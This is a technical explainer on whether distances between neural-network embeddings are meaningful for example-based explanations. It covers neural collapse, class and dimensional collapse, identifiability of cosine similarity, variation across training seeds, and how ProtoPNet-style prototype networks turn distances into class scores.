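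They prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. In a classifier, a final linear layer multiplies the embedding by one weight vector per class to get the class scores. Cross-entropy is small when the correct class has by far the highest score. If the embeddings cannot exceed a fixed length, the same simplex minimizes this loss, and each weight vector points towards its class's vertex.

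The fourth assumption is that embeddings are labeled points that can be placed anywhere, regardless of the images they represent. The proof would therefore apply equally well if the labels had been assigned at random. But when Graf and colleagues replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones, training with the supervised contrastive loss took disproportionately longer to fit them, and beyond about 80% it failed to do so in the time allowed. The images' appearance evidently still affects which of them an encoder can easily place together.

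### Two hundred bird species

Suppose the training set contains 200 bird species and the encoder reaches the optimum with embeddings of length 1. The 200 class vectors add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum consists of 200 ones and 200 × 199 copies of c, so

0 = 200 + 200 × 199 × c, which gives c = −1/199 ≈ −0.005.

The distance between any two species is then √(2 − 2c) = √2.01005 ≈ 1.418.

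In the embedding space, a photograph of a sparrow lies at distance 0 from every other sparrow photograph, so they all tie as its nearest neighbour. It lies at distance 1.418 from every photograph of a wren or pelican. These distances are enough to identify the species perfectly, but they carry no information about which species look alike or how two sparrows differ in age, plumage or pose.

A new photograph's embedding can lie away from the vertices. Suppose it is 0.8 times the sparrow vector plus 0.6 times the wren vector, rescaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity is then about 0.80 to the sparrow vertex, 0.60 to the wren vertex and −0.01 to each of the other 198, so the network has placed the bird between two species. But the similarity is 0.80 to every stored sparrow, so the choice of which sparrow to show the user would be arbitrary.

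For 200 species, this arrangement needs at least 199 dimensions. ProtoPNet's smallest setting, 128 dimensions, fits at most 129 equidistant classes, so some species would have to lie closer together than others. The theorem does not cover that case, and the loss alone does not guarantee that the closer species are the ones that look alike.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found the same geometry in ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy. They kept training after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly, and gave the name neural collapse to the pattern that emerged. Let h be an embedding, μ_c the mean embedding of class c, μ_G the mean over all classes, C the number of classes, and w_c and b_c the final layer's weight vector and constant for class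 c. The pattern has four properties:

1. Embeddings converge on their class mean. The within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, goes to zero.
2. The centred means μ_c − μ_G become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). They form a regular simplex.
3. The weight vectors w_c become proportional to the centred means.
4. The classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean: the class with the largest w_c·h + b_c becomes the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖.

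The first two properties imply the other two, by the algebra that links class means to a linear classifier. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, and measured the network with the best final test accuracy for each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. The measures of all four properties moved towards their limits and kept moving after the training error was almost zero.

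The fourth property matters most for explanations by distance, because it means that an ordinary classifier, which nobody designed to compare distances, behaves more and more like one that does. Papyan and colleagues count better interpretability among the benefits, and a rule that picks the nearest class mean is easier to explain than a set of unrelated weight vectors. But a class mean is an average of embeddings rather than a photograph, and the prototypes of a class in a prototype network can also converge on that mean.

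They also infer from the symmetry that a collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. A sparrow would then be no more likely to be mistaken for a wren than for a pelican. This is a property of the exact limit, so how far it applies to real networks depends on how close they come to that limit, and for which images.

### Training images and new images

Graf and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with either the supervised contrastive loss or cross-entropy. The contrastive loss reached 824.731, compared with a theoretical minimum of 824.487, and training for five times as long lowered it to 824.523. The cross-entropy loss ended at 0.000248, more than three times its minimum of 0.0000764. The contrastive network had tighter classes than the cross-entropy network, and its class means were closer to a simplex.

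One discrepancy came from the architecture. ResNet-18 sets negative numbers to zero before it outputs the embedding, so the cosine between two class means cannot fall below 0, whereas a simplex of ten classes requires −1/9. With 100 classes the required cosine is −1/99, so the discrepancy is barely visible. Papyan and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the overall mean first. For example, ten unit vectors along ten different axes have cosines of 0 before centring and −1/9 after, while the distance between any two stays at √2. A cosine-based prototype network can therefore give different similarities depending on whether it centres its embeddings, although the points have the same arrangement.

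All these theorems concern training images, and Papyan and colleagues measured the first three properties only on training images. They tested the fourth on new images and found that, as training went on, the network increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean. Even so, new images need not collapse onto the right mean. On ImageNet, their ResNet classified at least 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 64.45% of the test images. If it mostly follows the nearest-mean rule, roughly a third of new images land nearer to the mean of a wrong class.

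Training past the point of zero training error strengthened the collapse and usually raised test accuracy slightly. By the end of training, accuracy had risen in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. It fell in the other three, by as much as 2.7 points for one network on ImageNet.

Users normally want explanations for new images, but the prototypes normally come from training images. The explanation then compares a point that may lie anywhere in the embedding space with prototypes whose embeddings have partly merged.

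### Class collapse and its remedies

*Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) examines whether embeddings trained on broad classes can still separate the subclasses within them when each class shrinks to a point, which the paper calls class collapse. Its test classifier compares an embedding with the mean of each subclass and counts as correct only if it rates the right subclass as clearly more probable than the wrong one. If all training images of a class have the same embedding, the subclass means are also the same, so both subclasses get the same probability. The paper proves that the error on new images then approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows.

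In practice, the loss of detail was large but far from total. Chen, Fu and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 images only as animals or vehicles, trained an encoder, froze it and then trained a linear classifier to recognize the original ten classes. The supervised contrastive loss gave 51.8% accuracy, and InfoNCE, which uses no labels, gave 77.6%. If the embeddings had collapsed to two points, no classifier could have exceeded 20%, because it would have had to give all animals one label and all vehicles another. An encoder trained only to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest still allowed 95.4% accuracy on the ten digits.

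The first remedy adds a version of InfoNCE in which the negatives are other images of the same class, which pushes the embeddings of two sparrows, for example, apart. If this term has too little weight, the class stays collapsed, and if it has too much, the classes blend into a uniform spread. A moderate weight raised accuracy by 25.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.6 on CIFAR-100, perhaps because classes collapse more easily when there are few of them, and CIFAR-10 has two broad classes while CIFAR-100 has 20.

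This loss spreads a class out, but it too allows the sparrows to trade places, so something else has to tie the position of an embedding to the content of the image. Augmentation does this to some extent, and removing it lowered accuracy by 35.4 points. Chen, Fu and colleagues also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it, and append this vector to the embedding. With both the spreading loss and the autoencoder, accuracy over five datasets was on average 11.1 points higher than with the supervised contrastive loss alone.

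Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, work out exactly how much spreading is necessary when one mixes the supervised loss with ordinary self-supervised contrastive loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_supervised + λ L_self-supervised.

For m classes of n images each, every optimal arrangement belongs to one family, the Simplex-to-Simplex Embedding Model. It has a single parameter δ between 0 and 1, and the cosine between two images of the same class is

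1 − δ² · mn/(mn − 1).

At δ = 0 each class is a point, and the points form a simplex. At δ = 1 all mn images are equally far apart, whatever their class. Classes avoid collapse if and only if

λ > (mn − 1 + e^z) / (mn − n + n·e^z), where z = m / ((m − 1)τ).

For 200 species with 30 photographs each, the threshold is about 0.04 at a temperature of 0.1 but 0.97 at 0.5. At the higher temperature, almost the entire loss would have to be self-supervised. The proof requires at least mn − 1 dimensions, which is 5,999 here. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 128 dimensions, the measured variation within classes still matched the predictions.

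Lee and colleagues object to the class-conditional term in Chen, Fu and colleagues' *Perfectly Balanced* because, taken alone, it has an optimum in which images of one class lie farther from each other than from images of other classes. This is a good reason not to give the term too much weight, but it does not show that the mixture used in the paper has the same fault.

Lee and colleagues then trained a larger network on 100 ImageNet classes at temperature 0.1 and tested it on 11 other datasets. For unit vectors, the within-class and between-class variances add up to at most 1. The typical distance in the table is the square root of twice the within-class variance.

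| Self-supervised share λ | Within-class variance | Typical distance within a class | Average accuracy, 11 datasets | Accuracy on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.17 | 68.0% | 36.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 0.39 | 68.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.52 | 69.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.81 | 68.4% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 1.29 | 63.1% | 30.4% |

With the purely supervised loss, two training images of the same class were typically 0.17 apart, while a simplex would put different classes about 1.42 apart. Although the collapse was nearly complete, accuracy on new datasets was only a point below the best. This is probably partly because Lee and colleagues measured the variance at the output of the small extra network but the accuracy on the encoder's own embedding, one step earlier. That embedding can keep detail that the later output has lost.

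At the optimum, the cosine formula gives the same value for every pair of images in a class, so two nearly identical sparrows are exactly as far apart as a fledgling and an adult. This is awkward for explanations based on distance. The remedy restores distances within a class, but the loss does not make them reflect resemblance.

### Dimensional collapse

Embeddings can also lose detail through *dimensional* collapse, in which they stay apart but vary in only some of the available directions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method without labels, on ImageNet. They measured how much the 128-number embeddings of validation images varied in each independent direction. Embeddings uniform on the sphere would vary equally in all 128 directions, but the variation was practically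 zero in several, so the trained network fell well short of uniformity.

Jing and colleagues found two causes by analysing simple linear networks. One is strong augmentation, which may make two views of the same image differ more along some directions than different images do. For example, if random colour shifts change a photograph's colours more than real birds differ in colour, the pull between views outweighs the push between images, and the network's weight for colour shrinks towards zero.

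The second cause operates even when augmentation is weak, if the network has at least two layers. In such a network, the strength of a direction is the product of one factor from each layer, σ₁ and σ₂, and training increases σ₁ at a rate proportional to σ₁σ₂². If both factors start at 0.5, σ₁σ₂² is 0.125, and if both start at 0.1, it is 0.001. The weaker direction therefore grows 125 times more slowly at first, other things being equal, and may never become as strong as the other.

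A missing direction can be harmless, since ten perfectly collapsed classes span only nine dimensions. But if the missing direction stood for colour, a yellow bird and a brown bird of the same shape would get the same embedding, so distance could not tell them apart. Training SimCLR with the extra network also prevented the collapse that appeared in the encoder's own embedding without it.

### What a small distance leaves out

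Training without labels might seem the natural way to keep the detail that labels remove. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that the two kinds of training are closer than they look. They compare a variant of InfoNCE with a supervised version that leaves out negatives of the anchor's own class. With C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

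log(1 + e²/(C − 1)),

which is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.036 for 200. The reason is that only about one negative in 200 belongs to the anchor's own species, so leaving these out changes little. The supervised version has the familiar optimum, with collapsed classes on a simplex.

The bound is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its formula has no temperature term, and by the same argument a temperature of 0.1 would turn e² into e²⁰, which would make the bound useless for 200 classes. The bound also holds for every way of dividing the images into groups of equal size, including random ones, so it cannot explain why the embeddings group by species. Luthra and colleagues point out that two losses can be close in value without producing similar embeddings.

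Their measurements are more informative. They computed two ratios for pairs of classes. The first is the total variance within a class divided by the squared distance between the two class means. The second uses only the variance along the line joining the means. On both training and test images, training without labels lowered the first ratio only moderately but the second by about a factor of ten. The supervised version lowered both substantially. With 100 labelled images per class, assigning each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest class mean was correct 85.3% of the time after training without labels and 95.7% of the time with the supervised version.

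For explanations by example, both outcomes have a drawback. In a nearly collapsed class, all members get nearly the same score. A within-class variance of 0.014, as in the first row of the table, corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.986 between two images of the class. A user who sees 0.99 next to a stored sparrow learns that the network placed the input among the sparrows, but most other stored sparrows would have scored about the same. The small differences may reflect real resemblance, as the digit experiment suggests, but she cannot tell from the score.

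An encoder that keeps more variety has the opposite problem, because distance adds up differences in all directions, including those that do not separate the classes. Suppose the means of sparrows and wrens lie 1 apart, and photographs of each species vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between the means and 0.2 in each of 50 other directions. Position along the line separates the species almost without error. But the average squared distance between two sparrows is 2 × (0.01 + 50 × 0.04) = 4.02, and only 0.02 of it comes from that line. Which stored sparrow is nearest to a new one would therefore depend almost entirely on features that do not distinguish the two species, such as the pose or the background.

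## When a distance between embeddings is well defined

If a researcher trains the bird network again on the same photographs with the same loss, the stored sparrow nearest to a new photograph may change, even if the network recognizes species exactly as well as before. This can happen because the data and the loss do not always determine the distances between embeddings. Some training methods allow many equally good sets of embeddings with different distances. Others determine the distances, but only under assumptions that real photographs may not meet.

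### Rescaling an axis

The clearest case comes from recommender systems that use matrix factorization. They learn one vector for each user and one for each film, and predict the user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that such a model can have many equally good solutions with different cosine similarities.

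Take one user and three films in two dimensions. Multiply every film's second coordinate by 4 and divide the user's second coordinate by 4.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| User | (3, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Film P | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Film Q | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Film R | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Predicted scores for P, Q, R | 10, 3, 4 | 10, 3, 4 |
| Cosine of P and Q | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Cosine of P and R | 0.447 | 0.894 |

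The recommendations are the same, but the film most similar to P changes from Q to R. Adding more users makes no difference, because the 4 and the ¼ cancel in every dot product.

Whether training leaves this choice open depends on the penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. Let X be the table of which user watched what, and let A and B be learned matrices. The rows of XA are the users' vectors, the rows of B are the films' vectors, and XABᵀ holds the predictions. A penalty on the product, λ‖ABᵀ‖², stays the same under any rescaling, because (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ for every invertible diagonal matrix D. A penalty on the two sets of vectors separately, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), can change. In the example, the sum of the squared coordinates is 32 before the rescaling and 47 after it, so this penalty is lower for the original vectors. Steck and colleagues show that the solution under the separate penalty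 is unique up to rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged.

Earlier work cited by Steck and colleagues found that models trained with the product penalty predict new data better than those trained with the separate penalty. But when the embedding has as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero. The separate penalty avoids this arbitrary choice of D, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines it determines are the most meaningful ones.

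They proved all this only for linear models, but they expect similar problems in deep networks. In a small demonstration in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden embeddings of trained classifiers by an invertible matrix and the final layer's weights by its inverse, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Cosine similarities shifted by an average of 0.133 for handwritten digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10. For both datasets, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap (the number of members in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.72. Cain takes this to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed, but it means that about 8.4 of the ten stayed the same, so only about 16% changed. Because Cain chose the matrices by hand, the experiment does not show how much embeddings differ between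 separate training runs.

An ordinary classifier has this freedom because its final layer does not use distances between embeddings. In a network that computes its output from distances to prototypes, stretching an axis would usually change the output. The problem is therefore most serious when someone explains a classifier that is already trained by searching for the nearest training photograph.

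### Normalizing during training

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that cosine similarity is sound as long as the training loss uses it too. If training forces every film's vector to have length 1, rescaling is normally no longer possible. For example, film R would move from (0, 1) to (0, 4), which is not allowed. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because (2, 1) and (2, 4) still point in different directions. (The paper's abstract says "during or after training", but its own theorem rules out the second option.)

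The proof leaves out cases in which stretching one axis makes up for shrinking another. Suppose the only two films lie at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying the first coordinates by 4/3 and the second by 3/4 moves them to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors still have length 1, and rescaling the users' vectors can offset the change, but the cosine between the films changes from −0.28 to 0.28. Such cases should be rare when there are many films whose vectors point in varied directions, so the conclusion mostly holds.

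Bouhsine concedes that the warning holds for recommenders trained on dot products and for any embeddings normalized only after training. It also holds for deep networks in which batch normalization, dropout and weight decay affect the scale of the axes in ways that are hard to trace. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on cosine similarity, so the two papers differ less in their advice than the reply's title implies.

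The reply rules out only one way of altering a finished set of embeddings. It does not show that a second training run would produce the same distances. The distances might differ, because swapping images in Wang and Liu's example leaves the loss unchanged even though all the embeddings there have length 1. Bouhsine reports no experiments that could show how often this matters.

### What identifiability means

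Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, so that any two versions of the model that fit the data equally well give it the same value. The coordinates of an embedding are almost never identifiable, because one can usually rotate the whole space without changing the fit. Rotation doesn't change distances, so they can be identifiable even when coordinates are not. In the recommender, the cosines between films are identifiable under the separate penalty but not under the product penalty.

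An identifiable distance can still be uninformative. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, give the example of a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between all others. The distances in a fully collapsed simplex are the same in every optimal solution, but they are nearly as uninformative.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

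A more useful guarantee would tie the distances to whatever makes the inputs differ, such as a bird's shape, colour and pose. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove one for InfoNCE. They suppose that some unknown process turns a vector of factors z into each image, and they assume the following:

- Different factors always produce different images.
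- The factors are spread evenly over a unit sphere.
- Given an image with factors z, its positive has factors z̃ with a probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how closely positives cluster around the anchor.
- The encoder is smooth, flexible enough to match this density and limited to outputs of one fixed length.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss with infinitely many negatives.

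The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where the density of positives that the encoder implies, proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), equals the true density. This means that f(x)·f(x̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ for every pair of images. The encoder therefore preserves all dot products up to a constant multiple, which only a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform change of scale can do. The distance between two embeddings is then proportional to the distance between the factors behind them.

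Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten artificial factors and a random network that turned them into data. The factors and the embeddings matched with an R² of 99.4% when the assumptions held and 98.1% to 99.9% when some of them failed. But they computed R² after fitting the best linear function from one to the other, so it stays high even if the encoder stretches some axes. The results under violated assumptions therefore show that the embeddings kept the information about the factors, but not that they preserved distances. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true factors for natural photographs, so the comparison is impossible there.

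For augmented images, the least realistic assumption is that every factor can vary between an image and its positive. Cropping a photograph of a sparrow, for example, does not change the shape of its beak. *The Loss Is Not Enough* proves that when augmentations leave some factors u fixed and change others v, rotations are no longer optimal. An encoder that shrinks v slightly and rescales the result to length 1 gets a strictly lower loss. Positives share u, so shrinking v brings each positive pair closer together, while the embeddings stay almost as evenly spread.

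In experiments with three artificial factors, holding one fixed lowered R² from about 1.00 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five generating processes. For the fifth, R² fell to 0.72, with large differences between runs. Encoders built to invert the known process brought R² back to at least 0.88, but nobody can build such an encoder for bird photographs because the process that generates them isn't known. All the embeddings in these experiments had length 1, so normalizing during training does not guarantee that distances reflect the factors behind the data.

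### Measuring along the data

Syrota and colleagues change the distance rather than the model. Their result concerns generative models, which use a decoder network to turn a point in the embedding space back into an image or other data. The decoder's outputs form a curved surface in the space of all possible images. Two equally good models can assign different coordinates to this surface, as two map projections do to the same mountains. The length of the shortest path along the surface, called the geodesic distance, does not depend on the coordinates. One computes it by searching for the curve between two embeddings that is shortest once decoded.

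The proof assumes that the embedding space is closed and bounded, and that the decoder is smooth, gives different points different outputs and has a nonzero derivative in every direction. It also assumes that all equally good decoders produce the same surface. Under these assumptions, geodesic distance is identifiable, but straight-line distance between embeddings is not unless the model is restricted to surfaces without curvature.

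To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points on each of two datasets, three classes of handwritten digits and photographs of faces, and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each model. The decoder used for faces might give two points the same output. On both datasets, geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did. The paper's significance test uses the expected result as its null hypothesis, so the p-value of 1.00 is not evidence for that result, but the t-statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 would easily reject the opposite hypothesis.

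Geodesic distances would be hard to use for prototype explanations. An encoder trained by metric learning has no decoder, and someone must also choose how to measure small differences between images, which affects every distance. Even where a geodesic distance is available, it would be more stable but not faithful to a network that computes its output from straight-line distances.

### What different losses measure

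Different losses can also produce different distances from the same training images. In *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022) examined the networks that Musgrave and colleagues had trained with 14 losses or variants. Nine were ranking losses, which compare training images with each other, and five were classification losses, which compare images with learned class vectors such as proxies.

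To separate the properties of an image, they rendered 100,000 pictures of cars, setting eleven properties of each picture independently at random, including the car's model, its rotation and the height of the sun. For each picture they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had the same value of a property and compared this with the number expected by chance. The score is the difference between the two numbers, measured in standard deviations, and a score above 2.58 is significant at the 1% level. The networks had been trained only to distinguish car models in real photographs.

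| Property | Ranking losses | Classification losses | No metric learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 57.9 | 56.9 | 50.6 |
| Car rotation | 39.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Camera height | 20.7 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| Sun elevation | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Brightness of car colour | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Brightness of background | 2.2 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Direction of sun | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ranking losses made the embeddings more sensitive to rotation and camera height, and classification losses made them more sensitive to colours and the sun's elevation. These differences were statistically significant but small. Losses within a group sometimes differed by more than the groups did. Among the ranking losses, for example, the rotation score was 37.4 for the triplet loss and 41.0 for Multi Similarity. Proxy-NCA had the highest scores for sun elevation (9.8) and the brightness of the car's colour (5.7).

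Judging by the last column, much of the sensitivity probably came from the ImageNet pretraining that all the networks shared. Large scores can also reflect modest effects, because there were so many pictures. The ranking losses scored 39.1 for rotation, which means that roughly 24% of the neighbours faced the same way, compared with 12.5% by chance. They scored 8.3 for sun elevation, which means that about 35.5% of the neighbours matched, compared with 33.3% by chance.

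Kobs and colleagues also computed which pixels most affected each embedding. On product photographs, the maps for two losses of the same kind correlated at 57% to 69%, while the maps for a ranking loss and a classification loss correlated at 43% to 55%. On cars and birds, the average correlations were about 85% and 90%, with almost no difference between same-kind and mixed pairs.

### What changes with the random seed

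Even with the same loss, training runs can differ in their random starting weights and the random order of the images, both set by a number called the seed. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that score each class by the dot product of an embedding and a class vector. If two such classifiers give identical probabilities for every input, and their class vectors span the whole space, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map can still change distances, as it did in Cain's experiment.

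If two networks' probabilities are only nearly identical, their embeddings need not be related even in this way. The proof constructs a second network from the first by moving whole classes of embeddings, together with their class vectors, to new positions. When the class vectors are long, both networks give almost all the probability to the correct class, so their outputs are nearly identical even though different classes are neighbours in each network.

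Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The example is somewhat extreme because the embeddings had only two dimensions, where ten classes cannot all be equally far apart. The two networks' probabilities also differed considerably, so the example illustrates the theorem but does not meet its conditions. On artificial data, wider networks agreed more closely across seeds.

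Networks seem to learn more similar embeddings when they start from the same pretrained weights. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports an average similarity of about 0.89 between two networks fine-tuned from the same weights on bird photographs with different seeds, and about 0.80 between networks with different pretraining. Changing the seed still changed some of the visual concepts the networks learned, and retraining from scratch would probably change more.

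Suppose five bird networks trained with different seeds all classify a photograph as a sparrow, but three place it nearest to Sparrow A and two place it nearest to Sparrow B. Each network may have used the distance it reports, so all five explanations can be faithful. But the user cannot conclude that the new bird resembles Sparrow A more than Sparrow B, because the answer depends on which network she uses. Training several networks and counting how often they agree would show her how stable the comparison is. Even if all five agreed, they might do so because of something they all learned from the same pretraining, such as sensitivity to the camera angle.

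## How a prototype network turns distances into a decision

A prototype network computes its output from the distances between an input's embedding and a set of prototypes. These networks differ in where the prototypes come from and how fast a prototype's influence fades with distance. Both affect what a user can conclude when she sees a new bird next to Sparrow B.

### Class means

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, wanted a classifier that could learn a new class from as few as one or five examples. Their network embeds the examples of each class k and takes the mean of these embeddings as the class's prototype, c_k. For an input with embedding z, the probability of class k is

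p(k) = exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖z − c_j‖²).

Each training step imitates the task. The computer draws some classes at random, computes their means from a few images and adjusts the encoder so that the network gives the right class a high probability for other images of those classes. As with proxies, each image moves towards the vector for its own class and away from the others, but here the network calculates that vector from real examples.

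In the earlier bird example, the two stored sparrows at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a mean of (0.8, 0.4), and the only wren is at (0, 1). The new photograph at (0.8, 0.6) has a squared distance of 0.04 to the sparrow mean and 0.80 to the wren. The difference is 0.76, so the probability of "sparrow" is 1/(1 + e^−0.76), or about 68%.

Expanding the squared distance gives

−‖z − c_k‖² = −‖z‖² + 2c_k·z − ‖c_k‖².

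The term −‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score is w_k·z + b_k, with w_k = 2c_k and b_k = −‖c_k‖². In the example, the scores are 0.96 for the sparrow and 0.20 for the wren, which again differ by 0.76. Choosing the nearest mean is therefore linear classification, as in the final layer of an ordinary network, except that an ordinary layer can set each b_k independently of w_k. Snell and colleagues suspect that this linearity does no harm because the encoder can learn all the complexity the task needs.

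The algebra also shows that the output depends only on the differences between squared distances. Suppose we move both prototypes by (3, 4), which is at right angles to the line between them. The squared distances from the new photograph become 23.44 and 24.20, but their difference is still 0.76. The difference stays the same for every other photograph too, so the network would make exactly the same predictions with prototypes far from the embedding of every bird photograph. A class mean can't end up far away like this because it lies among the embeddings of its class. Learned prototypes need an additional constraint for "close to the prototype" to be meaningful.

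As with proxies, there is usually no photograph of a class mean, unless the class has only a single example.

### Learned prototypes and a decoder

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that learns its prototypes during training. It contains an autoencoder, with an encoder that compresses each handwritten digit from 784 pixels to 40 numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers back into an image. The 15 prototypes are also vectors of 40 numbers, so the decoder can draw them too. To classify a digit, the network computes its squared distance to each prototype, then uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the distances for each class.

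The loss is E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂. E is the cross-entropy of the classification, and R is the average squared error of the autoencoder's reconstructions. For m prototypes p_j and n training images x_i, the other two terms are

R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖²,

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖².

R₁ pulls each prototype towards the nearest training embedding, which keeps it from drifting away from the data. R₂ pulls each training embedding towards its nearest prototype, regardless of class. Li and colleagues tested the two terms on a network trained to recognize the viewing angle in rendered pictures of cars. When they left out R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars. When they left out only R₂, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer represented all the data.

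The network's reasoning is less intuitive than the pictures suggest, because it works mostly by elimination. It multiplies each distance by a learned weight, and the distance is large when the match is poor. The prototype that looks like a 4, for example, has a weight of −21.75 for the class "4". A handwritten 6 is far from this prototype, so the score for "4" drops sharply. The scores for the other wrong digits drop in the same way, and the network chooses "6" because its score drops the least. A user who sees only the nearest 6 therefore misses most of the calculation.

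One prototype looks like a 2 when decoded, but its weights are −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Li and colleagues interpret it as a prototype shared by the three digits and point out that, without its tail, the image would resemble a 7. A user who saw it would probably still take it as evidence about 2s.

The individual prototypes also have less influence on the predictions than one might expect. If W_kj is the weight of prototype j for class k, the score of class k expands to

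Σ_j W_kj ‖z − p_j‖² = (Σ_j W_kj)‖z‖² − 2(Σ_j W_kj p_j)·z + Σ_j W_kj ‖p_j‖².

The prototypes affect the predictions only through three sums per class. Any other set of prototypes and weights with the same sums would give the same predictions, so the terms R₁ and R₂ do more than the classification itself to make the displayed prototypes representative.

### ProtoPNet, step by step

ProtoPNet, the network by Chen and colleagues, compares parts of images and converts each distance into a score that is high for a close match. It classifies a photograph of a bird in five steps:

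1. The encoder turns the photograph, which has 224 × 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 × 7 vectors. Each vector stands for one region of the image.
2. The network computes the squared distance d² from each of these 49 vectors to each part prototype. There are ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant.
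4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by that species' weights and adds them up. A softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

With ε = 0.0001, the scores are as follows.

| Squared distance d² | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. One perfect match scores higher than ten prototypes at a squared distance of 1, whose scores add up to 6.93. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing. With the same ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The highest possible score is log(1/ε), so a user needs to know ε to tell how good a match 6.5 is.

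Suppose there are two species with two prototypes each, and each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. A photograph has squared distances of 0.01 to the sparrow head, 0.1 to the sparrow wing, 0.1 to the wren head and 1 to the wren wing. The sparrow's similarity scores add up to 4.61 + 2.40 = 7.01, and the wren's to 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09, so the probability of "sparrow" is about 98%. If the wren wing matched perfectly, the wren's total would rise to 11.61 and its probability to 99%, even though the sparrow's head and wing would match as well as before.

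Unlike the weighted distances in Li and colleagues' network, these scores don't reduce to a few sums, because the logarithm makes each prototype matter most for points near it. Moving all the prototypes far from the data would now change the predictions.

Taking the maximum in step 4 discards the position of the match and the number of matches. A wing in an odd place counts as much as one in the right place if its vector is the same, and two matching wings count the same as one. The network can still show the user which grid cell scored best, but enlarging a 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph locates the evidence only roughly.

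### The cluster and separation terms

Cross-entropy alone does not require any part of a sparrow photograph to be close to a sparrow prototype. It can be low as long as the sparrow's score is higher than the others. Chen and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss, the cluster cost and the separation cost:

Clst = average over images of min d² to a prototype of the image's own class,

Sep = −(average over images of min d² to a prototype of another class).

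In both formulas, the minimum runs over all 49 grid vectors as well as over the prototypes.

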